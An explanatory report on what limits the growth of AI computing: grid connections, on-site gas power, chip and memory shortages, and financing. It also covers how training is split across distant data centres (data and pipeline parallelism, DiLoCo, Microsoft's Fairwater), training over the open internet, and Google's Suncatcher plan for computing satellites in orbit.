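The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that a data centre takes two to three years to build, but that the wider energy system needs longer. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. The grid could not connect all of them without a huge expansion, though many will probably never be built.

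Some American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the demand it serves, so a data centre using a gigawatt needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas generation. An AI data centre's servers can also change their power use by more than half of their capacity within a second, and batteries can smooth out these swings.

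Gas turbines are also in short supply. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site power is necessarily faster for large projects. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Delay is a bigger problem than the price of the power equipment. The power plant and transmission lines for the Ohio campus would cost about $37 billion for at least 10 gigawatts of supply, or up to $3.7 billion per gigawatt. That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of a data centre's cost per gigawatt of IT power. A year without electricity would leave about $26 billion of servers and network equipment idle for each gigawatt, so developers have good reason to pay extra to get power sooner.

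Chip manufacturing also limits how much computing can grow, and building more power stations would not remove this limit. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. The IEA expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Another bottleneck is packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory into one unit. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists it among the limits in the agency's latest outlook.

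Technology companies have so far found the money for rapid growth. The largest spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected their spending to rise another 75 per cent in 2026, to around $700 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $700 billion would pay for about 18 gigawatts of IT power, though not all of the money goes to AI.

Paying for more computing is becoming harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. But in a case study of Anthropic published that August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

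Such projects can depend heavily on guarantees. At the Ohio campus, Nvidia could have to cover up to $105 billion of any loss in the site's value, according to Deutscher. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that the guarantee applies only if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent in specified ways. OpenAI starts paying for each part of the campus only when that part is ready, and it plans to pay with both revenue and money from investors. A fall in investors' confidence could therefore stop the later stages.

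At today's prices, money would become a hard limit well before data centres used as much electricity as the world now generates. Adding the roughly 3,450 gigawatts needed, at $38 billion per gigawatt, would cost $131 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. At the $700 billion a year that the largest technology companies now spend, the expansion would take nearly 190 years.

Local opposition can delay projects that already have funding and electricity, and Epoch AI lists political resistance among the possible causes of delay for the sites due by 2028. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres as concerns about electricity prices and the environment grow. The effect on prices depends partly on the local grid. A data centre can raise prices where supply is tight by making new investment necessary, but it can lower them where there is spare capacity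 by making fuller use of existing equipment.

OpenAI's promises in Ohio address concerns about prices and the environment. The project will pay for its own grid upgrades, recirculate its cooling water instead of evaporating it, and give $40 million to community projects, on top of $40 million from SB Energy.

Local opposition affects particular sites rather than the whole industry, because a developer can look for land in another county. If restrictions spread, companies may build more in remote places, abroad or on federal land. The Ohio and Kentucky projects both use land at former federal uranium enrichment sites. Opposition could therefore spread computing out more without making the total much smaller.

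### Could automated industry grow much faster?

Some researchers expect AI to remove many of these limits by doing industrial work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI systems would at first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would run the factories and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an industry could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology, if AI had automated all intellectual work.

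If data-centre power doubled every year, it would grow from 55 gigawatts to today's world electricity generation in six years, and to the power of all the sunlight falling on the Earth in less than 22 years. Solar power does not rule out doubling times of around a year, because a panel in a sunny place takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. But an industry growing at that rate would have to put nearly all its energy into making more panels, leaving little for computing.

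*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Its main argument is that companies could add AI workers much faster than the human population grows. If machines can do nearly all jobs, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. The paper considers nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is not justified.

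A power station illustrates the bottleneck objection. Suppose it takes three years, one for permits and public hearings and two for manufacturing and construction. If robots did the physical work ten times as fast, the project would still take 1.2 years, so it would be finished only 2.5 times as fast. Better robots could save at most another 0.2 years, and any further savings would require faster approvals. Supporters of the fast scenario can reply that governments might speed up approvals if the economic or military benefits were large enough, so the disagreement is partly about politics.

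Official forecasts are far more modest. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, compared with a future without that growth. It expects most of the growth to be in office-based services and rich countries, where extra growth uses relatively little energy. The estimate is based on modelling how much AI could raise productivity task by task. The modelling does not cover robots building factories without people, so the estimate is weak evidence against that scenario.

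Current construction plans still depend on human labour. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years. The IEA found that bottlenecks in energy equipment and advanced chip manufacturing had tightened since its 2025 report. If automated industry were starting to take off, waiting times for turbines, memory and grid equipment should be getting shorter.

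## Can distant data centres work as one AI system?

Data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart can train a model together almost as fast as one site with the same number of chips. NVIDIA has shown this with about 3,000 GPUs, and Microsoft has built a network meant to do it with hundreds of thousands. If the approach works at that scale, companies will be able to train models that need more power than any single campus can get. Success depends largely on how engineers divide the work, because some methods need the sites to exchange data once every few seconds and others need hundreds of exchanges in the same time.

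### Dividing a training run

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It works through the text in batches, often of millions of tokens. For each batch, the software calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing which way and how strongly to change it to reduce the model's errors. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly and starts the next batch.

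Two sites can share this work as follows:

1. Each site loads a full copy of the weights.
2. Each site takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
3. Each site computes a gradient from its own share.
4. The sites send each other their gradients and combine them.
5. Both sites make the same change to their weights, so the two copies stay identical.

Engineers call this data parallelism. Apart from small rounding differences, it gives the same result as training at one site, because the gradient for a batch is an average over its tokens:

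gradient for the batch = (A's share of the tokens × A's gradient) + (B's share × B's gradient)

The weights cannot change until the exchange is complete, so a slow link or a broken chip at one site delays both sites. But the amount of data exchanged depends on the number of parameters, not the batch size, so larger batches give the sites more computing to do between exchanges without increasing the data sent in each one.

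Engineers can also divide the model itself. A large language model has around 100 layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications, the main calculations inside each layer, across several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next calculation can start.

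Tensor parallelism splits each multiplication across several chips, so the chips need to be very close together. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a simplified model with two multiplications per layer, each done once on the way forward through the layers and once on the way back. With 100 layers, that makes 400 multiplications in sequence for every batch. If the chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, the signal between them would delay each multiplication by at least 5 milliseconds, adding at least 2 seconds per batch. Data parallelism has only two such delays per batch, which total 10 milliseconds.

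For pipeline parallelism, the delay depends on where the layers are. With half the layers at each of two sites, data crosses the link once on the way forward and once on the way back. With 100 layers at 100 sites, there would be 198 crossings and about a second of delay. Pipelines also leave chips idle, because the last layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers reduce this waiting by cutting the batch into pieces that follow one another through the layers:

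idle share of the time = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

Four stages with 12 pieces would be idle a fifth of the time, and with 60 pieces less than a twentieth.

A large training run combines these methods. NVIDIA recommends data or pipeline parallelism between sites and keeps tensor parallelism inside each one. Its software adds up the gradients within each site before sending the totals between sites, which greatly reduces the traffic.

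### A design for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) works through a much larger example. It uses 23 gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Data centres built next to them would use 10 gigawatts in total, including cooling. A 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect the sites, which together would hold about 51,000 racks and 3.7 million GPUs.

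The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the run would last about 100 days.

How often the sites must exchange gradients depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but above a certain size, known as the critical batch size, more text adds little accuracy. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI puts the critical size for this run at 1.1 billion tokens:

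2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million batches

100 days ÷ 1.8 million batches ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

The design allows each exchange to take up to 5 per cent of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds. The signal has to travel round the ring, and each site has to transmit the gradient at 16 bits per parameter:

travel: 4,800 kilometres × 5 microseconds per kilometre = 24 milliseconds

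transmission: 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

With a small allowance for switches, the total is about 220 milliseconds. Most of that time is due to the amount of data, and about a ninth is due to distance. Six petabits (6,000 terabits) per second is about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

Such a network would still add less than 0.2 per cent to the cost of the data centres and their computers. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, or $410 million in total. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

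The batch size is the least certain part of the design. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that size, the example run would need 32 million batches and would have to finish each one in 0.27 seconds. Five per cent of that time is 14 milliseconds, which is less than the signal needs to travel round the ring.

However, the 5 per cent limit assumes that all computing stops during an exchange. In practice, a site can send the gradients for the last layers while it is still computing the gradients for earlier layers. This overlap would allow smaller batches or slower links.

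### Training across 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA tested data parallelism over a long distance with a model of 340 billion parameters. Its engineers trained the model first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The two sites together ran at over 96 per cent of the speed of the single site. The GPUs achieved 49 per cent of their peak speed across two sites, compared with 51 per cent at one. The software cut the gradients into chunks and sent them while the GPUs continued computing, which hid most of the delay.

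A signal took 21 milliseconds to go to the other site and back, about twice as long as it would take over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds some delay. If the ring in Epoch AI's design also took twice as long to cross, an exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still just within the limit.

The test is good evidence that distance alone does not prevent joint training, but it was small. Its GPUs would fill only 43 racks of 72 GPUs each, and a cluster a thousand times larger would have many more broken chips and congested links. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells equipment for this kind of training.

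Researchers at Corning, which makes optical fibre, are more concerned about delay. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), they warn that separating sites by even tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the useful work GPUs do. They simulated two sites with up to 8,192 GPUs, comparing standard fibre with hollow-core fibre. Light in hollow-core fibre travels through air instead of glass, at nearly its full speed, so a signal would cross 1,000 kilometres in about 3.3 milliseconds instead of 5. But Epoch AI considers standard fibre fast enough at the scale of its 10-gigawatt design.

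According to Epoch AI, Google has already used data parallelism to train a leading model, Gemini 2.5, across several data-centre buildings near one another.

### Fairwater: short cables and distant sites

Microsoft is building the same kind of system at a much larger scale. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. A dedicated network links it to a Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the whole network at 120,000 miles of fibre, including new and repurposed cables.

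Microsoft keeps the cables inside each two-storey building short by packing the chips into liquid-cooled rows of about ten racks. Each row draws 1,360 kilowatts. Shortening a cable by 100 metres saves only half a microsecond, while the link to Wisconsin adds at least 5,600 microseconds.

It makes sense to pack chips closely within racks while also linking two distant sites, because the two kinds of link carry different traffic. Chips in a rack may exchange results hundreds of times per batch, so small time savings add up. The two sites need to combine their gradients only once per batch, and they can do much of that while computing continues. Microsoft therefore uses separate networks for traffic inside racks, between racks and between sites.

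Power and land explain why the sites are so far apart. Microsoft says spreading the work over several locations is necessary at its current scale. Epoch AI lists Atlanta as part of Microsoft's wide-area network. If the Wisconsin site reaches its projected size in 2028, it and the Atlanta site will together have 2.9 gigawatts of IT power, more than any single site on Epoch AI's list of projects due by then.

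The evidence that Fairwater already works as one machine is weaker than the evidence from NVIDIA's test. Microsoft announced the link in November 2025 but did not finish its first data centre at the Wisconsin site until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The company expects linked sites to finish jobs in weeks instead of months, but neither of its two announcements gives a measured training speed across both sites.

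### Exchanging results less often

Data parallelism needs an expensive link because the sites exchange a full gradient for every batch. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how much their weights have changed:

change at one site = weights after the last exchange − weights now

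average change = sum of the changes at all sites ÷ number of sites

The software treats the average change as a gradient and uses it to update a shared set of weights. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which works better than simply averaging the copies. Every site then continues from the shared weights. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps, they send one five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged results at every step.

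The copies drift apart between exchanges, so this method, unlike data parallelism, does not give the same result as training at one site. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes an experiment in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. It extrapolates from that result to estimate that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one.

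The original DiLoCo sends all the weights at once, so the link is idle most of the time and overloaded during exchanges. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. The sites still have to synchronise, so one slow site can delay the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a method that removes this last requirement. Separate groups of chips, called learners, train their own copies of the model without waiting for one another. A central program collects a fragment of the model from each learner that is ready. It waits briefly for slower ones, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back an updated fragment. If a chip fails, its learner can drop out and catch up later.

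*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. It gives the speed of the links between regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the whole model at that speed would take 38 to 96 seconds. The method instead sends one of 24 fragments of the model at each step, which would take about 2 to 4 seconds.

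The distant learners trained about as fast as learners in a single data centre. Douillard reports that the system was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distance. In their technical paper, the team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would install faster links first.

Google's figures for bandwidth and hardware failures come from simulations. In one, eight data centres trained a 5-billion-parameter model. To keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 if it sent its updates at four bits per number.

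Another simulation had 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88 per cent of the chips' time went to useful training. With data parallelism, the figure was 58 per cent if training could continue without the failed chips, and 27 per cent if it had to stop.

The team tested the effect on quality by training real models while simulating these failures. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew and trained on more text, but it is uncertain whether this continues at the largest scale. The largest model in such comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many.

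Engineers also do not know how far they can compress the updates. Reducing them from 16 bits per number to four made almost no difference to a 2-billion-parameter model, but at two bits the model's error rose by 32 per cent. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), a simulation study of long fibre links, finds that most of the possible saving comes from sending fewer bits. But nobody has measured how accurate the updates must be late in a language model's training, and the study's accuracy requirement comes from a model with only 22,000 parameters.

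### How delay limits a training run

Even with unlimited chips, a training run takes a minimum amount of time, because each batch depends on the one before and each layer on the previous layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest run that could finish in a given time. In their model, each layer needs four multiplications in sequence for every batch. Each multiplication takes at least a time t, which includes starting the calculation on a chip and combining the results over the network:

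shortest training time = 4 × layers × t × (training tokens ÷ batch size)

They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 120 × N² FLOP. Combining these gives:

largest run in FLOP = 3/160 × (batch size × training time ÷ (layers × t))²

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a training time of three months and a t of 9 microseconds, the estimated limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 40,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach this limit between six and seven years after Grok 4, or around 2032. Efficiency would start to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s, because the links between chips could not move data fast enough.

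The figure of 9 microseconds applies only if the chips are close together. If each multiplication involved chips 1,000 kilometres apart, t would be at least 5 milliseconds. The limit would fall by a factor of about 300,000, to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used.

Data parallelism between sites lowers the limit much less. Under these assumptions, the shortest possible batch takes 3.6 milliseconds. Adding 24 milliseconds for a signal to travel round Epoch AI's ring would make each batch nearly eight times as long. The limit would fall about 60-fold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still 800 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

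Later work has mainly changed the batch size. The limit grows with its square, so using DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens instead of 4 million raises the limit about 250-fold. The 1.1 billion tokens in Epoch AI's design would raise it about 76,000-fold, to nearly 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had already reached a similar figure, 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, under their most optimistic assumptions about batch size, and calculated that such a run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

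These larger figures are rough, because no leading model is publicly known to have been trained with a batch of a billion tokens. Epoch AI's example also uses 25 times as many tokens per active parameter as the formula assumes, which would lower the limit. But if batches can grow anywhere near that much, companies will run out of power or money long before delay stops them. DiLoCo reduces the waiting between sites but does not remove this limit, because each site must still do its calculations in sequence.

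### Work that spreads more easily

Inference is the easiest work to spread out, since separate copies of a model can answer different users independently. A copy too large for one rack may need several racks close together, but the other copies can be anywhere.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is also easier to divide between distant sites than pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program scores the results. The training software then changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so many sites can do it independently and send back the text.

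The text is tiny compared with a gradient. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model are 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. The sites need new weights from time to time but do not have to stop and wait for them. Epoch AI explains that the attempts often come from a model version two to five updates old.

The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using attempts generated on more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model, so most of the work could be done on distant machines. However, Prime Intellect chose a centralised cluster for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

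Teams of AI agents are also loosely coupled. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out longer tasks. Agents can divide up a project and exchange text and files, so the delay between distant sites is tiny compared with the time they spend writing.

Reinforcement learning and generating text for training are becoming more important. Epoch AI expects them to use much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's computing, so the pure pretraining run it considers is a deliberately hard case. A company could also do the pretraining at its largest campus and use smaller sites for the rest.

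### Why companies still want large sites

Epoch AI found the 23-site design technically feasible but expected companies to build single sites as large as they could before splitting up a training run. Long links can break, and engineers have to schedule work and save backups across many places. Each site needs its own permits, builders and skilled staff, and a fibre route through several states needs permission in each.

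A single site is also less risky if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites will work at one site, but a future method that needs constant communication might not work across distant sites.

There are also good reasons to split an AI system across several sites, mostly to do with power. Epoch AI cites research that found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity in the American grid if data centres cut their use for 22 hours a year. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, because a new power line for one AI company is a bad investment if that company goes bankrupt.

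Epoch AI expected single sites to reach about a gigawatt, and projects above 10 gigawatts to be spread over several sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. Companies have since gone further with single sites than Epoch AI expected. When it published the design, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, but the gas turbines for Colossus 2 now exceed that. OpenAI's Ohio campus would have 8 gigawatts of IT power in one place. If delays there leave customers waiting, linking smaller sites will become more attractive.

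### Training over the open internet

All the large projects above use sites that one company controls, with reserved links between them. Some smaller developers instead want to combine spare computers across the ordinary internet. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about one-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4.

Bandwidth is the main technical problem. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism over such connections would take eight days per batch and about 5,000 years in total. Exchanging results only every 500 steps would cut the total to roughly ten years. Also sending four bits per number instead of 32 would cut it to a little over one year.

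In practice, developers have trained smaller models across distant data centres. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, and the computers training it typically worked separately for 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Continuing to compute during the exchanges could avoid much of that waiting.

Most home computers could not hold a very large model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem by giving each computer only a few layers. It also needs less communication relative to computation as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that passes between them but quadruples the arithmetic inside them. *Agora* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, in a system that lets anyone contribute computers to a training run. It also concludes from a theoretical analysis that communication becomes less of an obstacle as models get larger.

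Finding enough computers may be harder. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, some 300 times less than a leading data centre could. To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI compared them with two other projects that rely on many scattered computers:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to study proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to leading models of 2023 and 2024.
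- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a gigawatt-scale site and a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The computation used in these networks' training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used for leading models has grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI does not expect internet training to catch up this decade, because a network would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware and would still lose some performance to infrequent exchanges.

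Companies that can afford large data centres have little reason to train models over the internet. But this method could still produce capable models, though less capable than the leading ones, without any single large site for a government to find or regulate.

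## Could AI computing move into orbit?

Companies could run large AI systems in orbit if launches became much cheaper, and two have started work on it. Google has a test satellite in orbit carrying four of its AI chips. SpaceX has permission to launch up to a million computing satellites but has not yet launched any. Physics does not rule out a gigawatt of computing in orbit, but the solar panels and radiators would take up about as much area as a gigawatt campus on the ground.

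### What orbit offers

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. Satellites in most low orbits pass through the Earth's shadow about 15 times a day, but a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of this bulge can turn the plane of an orbit once a year, so that the plane keeps facing the Sun. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous.

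In *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Beals (2025) writes that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth. The near-constant sunlight there also removes most of the need for batteries.

Satellites need no land and avoid the years-long wait for a grid connection. SpaceX received its licence ten months after applying, but it still has to build and launch the satellites.

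Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues set out Google's plan in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). They expect that terawatts of computing could fit in low dawn-dusk orbits. For comparison, all the world's power stations together generate about 3.5 terawatts.

### Panels and radiators for a gigawatt

The area of solar panels depends on the strength of the sunlight, the efficiency of the cells and how much of the panel they cover. Google's researchers assume 22 per cent efficiency and 90 per cent coverage:

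1,361 watts per square metre × 0.22 × 0.9 ≈ 270 watts per square metre

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 270 watts per square metre ≈ 3.7 square kilometres

The same average power would take about 25 square kilometres of panels in Texas.

Cooling is harder than the coldness of space suggests. A vacuum contains no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Pipes have to bring the heat from the chips to large flat radiators, which give it off at this rate:

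heat per square metre of surface = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (temperature in kelvin)⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, and good radiators reach about 0.9 out of a possible 1. A radiator with its edge towards the Sun can radiate from both sides. The table shows the area needed to get rid of one gigawatt of heat.

| Radiator temperature | Heat from both sides (watts per square metre) | Area for one gigawatt (square kilometres) |
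|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 750 | 1.3 |
| 60 °C | 1,260 | 0.8 |
| 100 °C | 1,980 | 0.5 |

Infrared light from the Earth warms the radiators, so radiators at 60 °C need about a tenth more area. Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips must be hotter than the radiators, because heat flows only from hot to cold.

At 60 °C, the panels and radiators together cover about 4.5 square kilometres. A gigawatt campus as dense as Stargate Abilene would cover 4.3 square kilometres, not counting the gas wells that supply it. Moving to orbit would therefore save a lot of the land used to supply energy, but it wouldn't make the AI system more compact.

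### Google's Suncatcher design

Google's Project Suncatcher would use many small satellites. Other designers have proposed single structures much larger than any rocket could carry. These would need fewer fast links between spacecraft, but people or robots would have to assemble them in space, and the structures would be harder to move out of the way of debris.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres. All stay within one kilometre of a central satellite, with neighbours roughly 100 to 200 metres apart. They fly in a single plane that faces the Sun, so they do not shade one another.

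Satellites this close together would normally drift apart, because those in lower orbits circle the Earth faster. Google's design gives every satellite a slightly different oval orbit that takes the same time to complete. Seen from the centre of the cluster, the other satellites circle once per orbit, and the whole group stays inside an oval two kilometres long and one kilometre high. The Earth's bulge disturbs this pattern, but the researchers calculate that slightly changing the cluster's shape would reduce the drift to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre, which small thrusters could correct.

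The paper does not fix the power of each satellite. If each had the 28 kilowatts that the researchers estimate for a Starlink V2 Mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, the cluster would have about 2.3 megawatts. That is enough for 16 of Microsoft's 140-kilowatt racks. A gigawatt would take about 36,000 such satellites. The number that fit in a cluster grows with the square of its radius, so at the same spacing:

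radius = 1 kilometre × √(36,000 ÷ 81) ≈ 21 kilometres

A gigawatt cluster would then be 42 kilometres long, with solar panels filling about half a per cent of the oval. Larger satellites could make the cluster smaller if they did not need wider gaps between them.

### Links between satellites

The satellites would exchange data by laser. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to thousands of kilometres. Google wants about 10 terabits per second, using the kind of equipment that connects computers inside data centres. This equipment needs to receive hundreds of times as much light as a long-range link does.

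Flying satellites close together solves the problem of sending enough data between them. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so over long distances the received power falls with the square of the distance, and satellites a tenth as far apart receive a hundred times as much light. At close enough range, one telescope 10 centimetres wide could carry 9.6 terabits per second, using 24 colours of light at 400 gigabits per second each. With satellites 320 metres apart, 16 smaller telescopes with separate beams could fit in the same area and carry about 150 terabits per second in total.

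In a laboratory bench test, Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second each way between one pair of transceivers. That is a twelfth of the speed planned for a single beam between two moving satellites.

### Radiation

Fast particles in space gradually wear out the material in chips, and a single particle can flip a bit and change a result. Google's researchers tested both effects by putting a Trillium TPU, one of the company's data-centre chips, in a proton beam at a laboratory in California.

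Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. In tests, the chip's memory first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000. Cumulative radiation damage should therefore not be a serious problem.

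Flipped bits are more of a concern. The chips produced a wrong result, with no warning, about once per 17 rads, which would be nearly nine times a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one request per second, this would corrupt about one answer in three million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this rate is probably acceptable for inference.

Training is more vulnerable, because all the chips contribute to the same weights. At the measured rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a silent error about every 36 seconds. Engineers already have ways to detect and correct errors, but the researchers write that the effect on training needs more study. The beam contained only protons, while cosmic rays also include heavier particles.

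### The prototype in orbit

Google's first Suncatcher satellite lifted off on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket on 1 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google built it with Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. It is about the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It will test how four TPUs cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures.

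At the end of October, Google received an AI response from a prototype satellite. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls it the first from a data-centre TPU in orbit. The response shows that the chips survived the launch and can run a model, but not yet how they will perform after years of radiation.

In 2025, Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 and use them to test laser links for AI work. Testing those links or formation flying requires more than one satellite, so the parts of the design that would make many satellites work as one computer have not yet been tested in orbit.

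### What launch and replacement would cost

Google's researchers think that orbital computing could become competitive if launches cost $200 per kilogram or less. They compare the cost of launching a power supply with the price of electricity on the ground:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = kilograms per kilowatt × launch price per kilogram ÷ years in orbit

A Starlink V2 Mini weighs 575 kilograms and lasts about five years. At roughly $3,600 per kilogram, an estimate of today's Falcon 9 price, the launch cost spread over that lifetime is about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it would fall to about $810. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity.

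The result depends heavily on the satellite. OneWeb's internet satellites weigh far more per kilowatt, and launching them would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year even at the lower price. An AI satellite would need servers, shielding and large radiators, so a Starlink is only a rough guide to its weight.

The forecast of $200 by about 2035 assumes that prices keep falling by 20 per cent every time the total mass launched by SpaceX doubles. The researchers start from the Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched:

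$1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ $200

400 tonnes × 2^9.85 ≈ 370,000 tonnes

Launching that much would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or 180 a year for ten years. Launching less than a third of that mass would lower the price to about $300. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast is very sensitive to its starting price, and the $1,800 they use is half the price they give for a Falcon 9 today.

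At a Starlink's weight per kilowatt, 370,000 tonnes is about 18 gigawatts of satellites. Launches may not become cheap until somebody pays for very large constellations, which few companies will do while launches are expensive.

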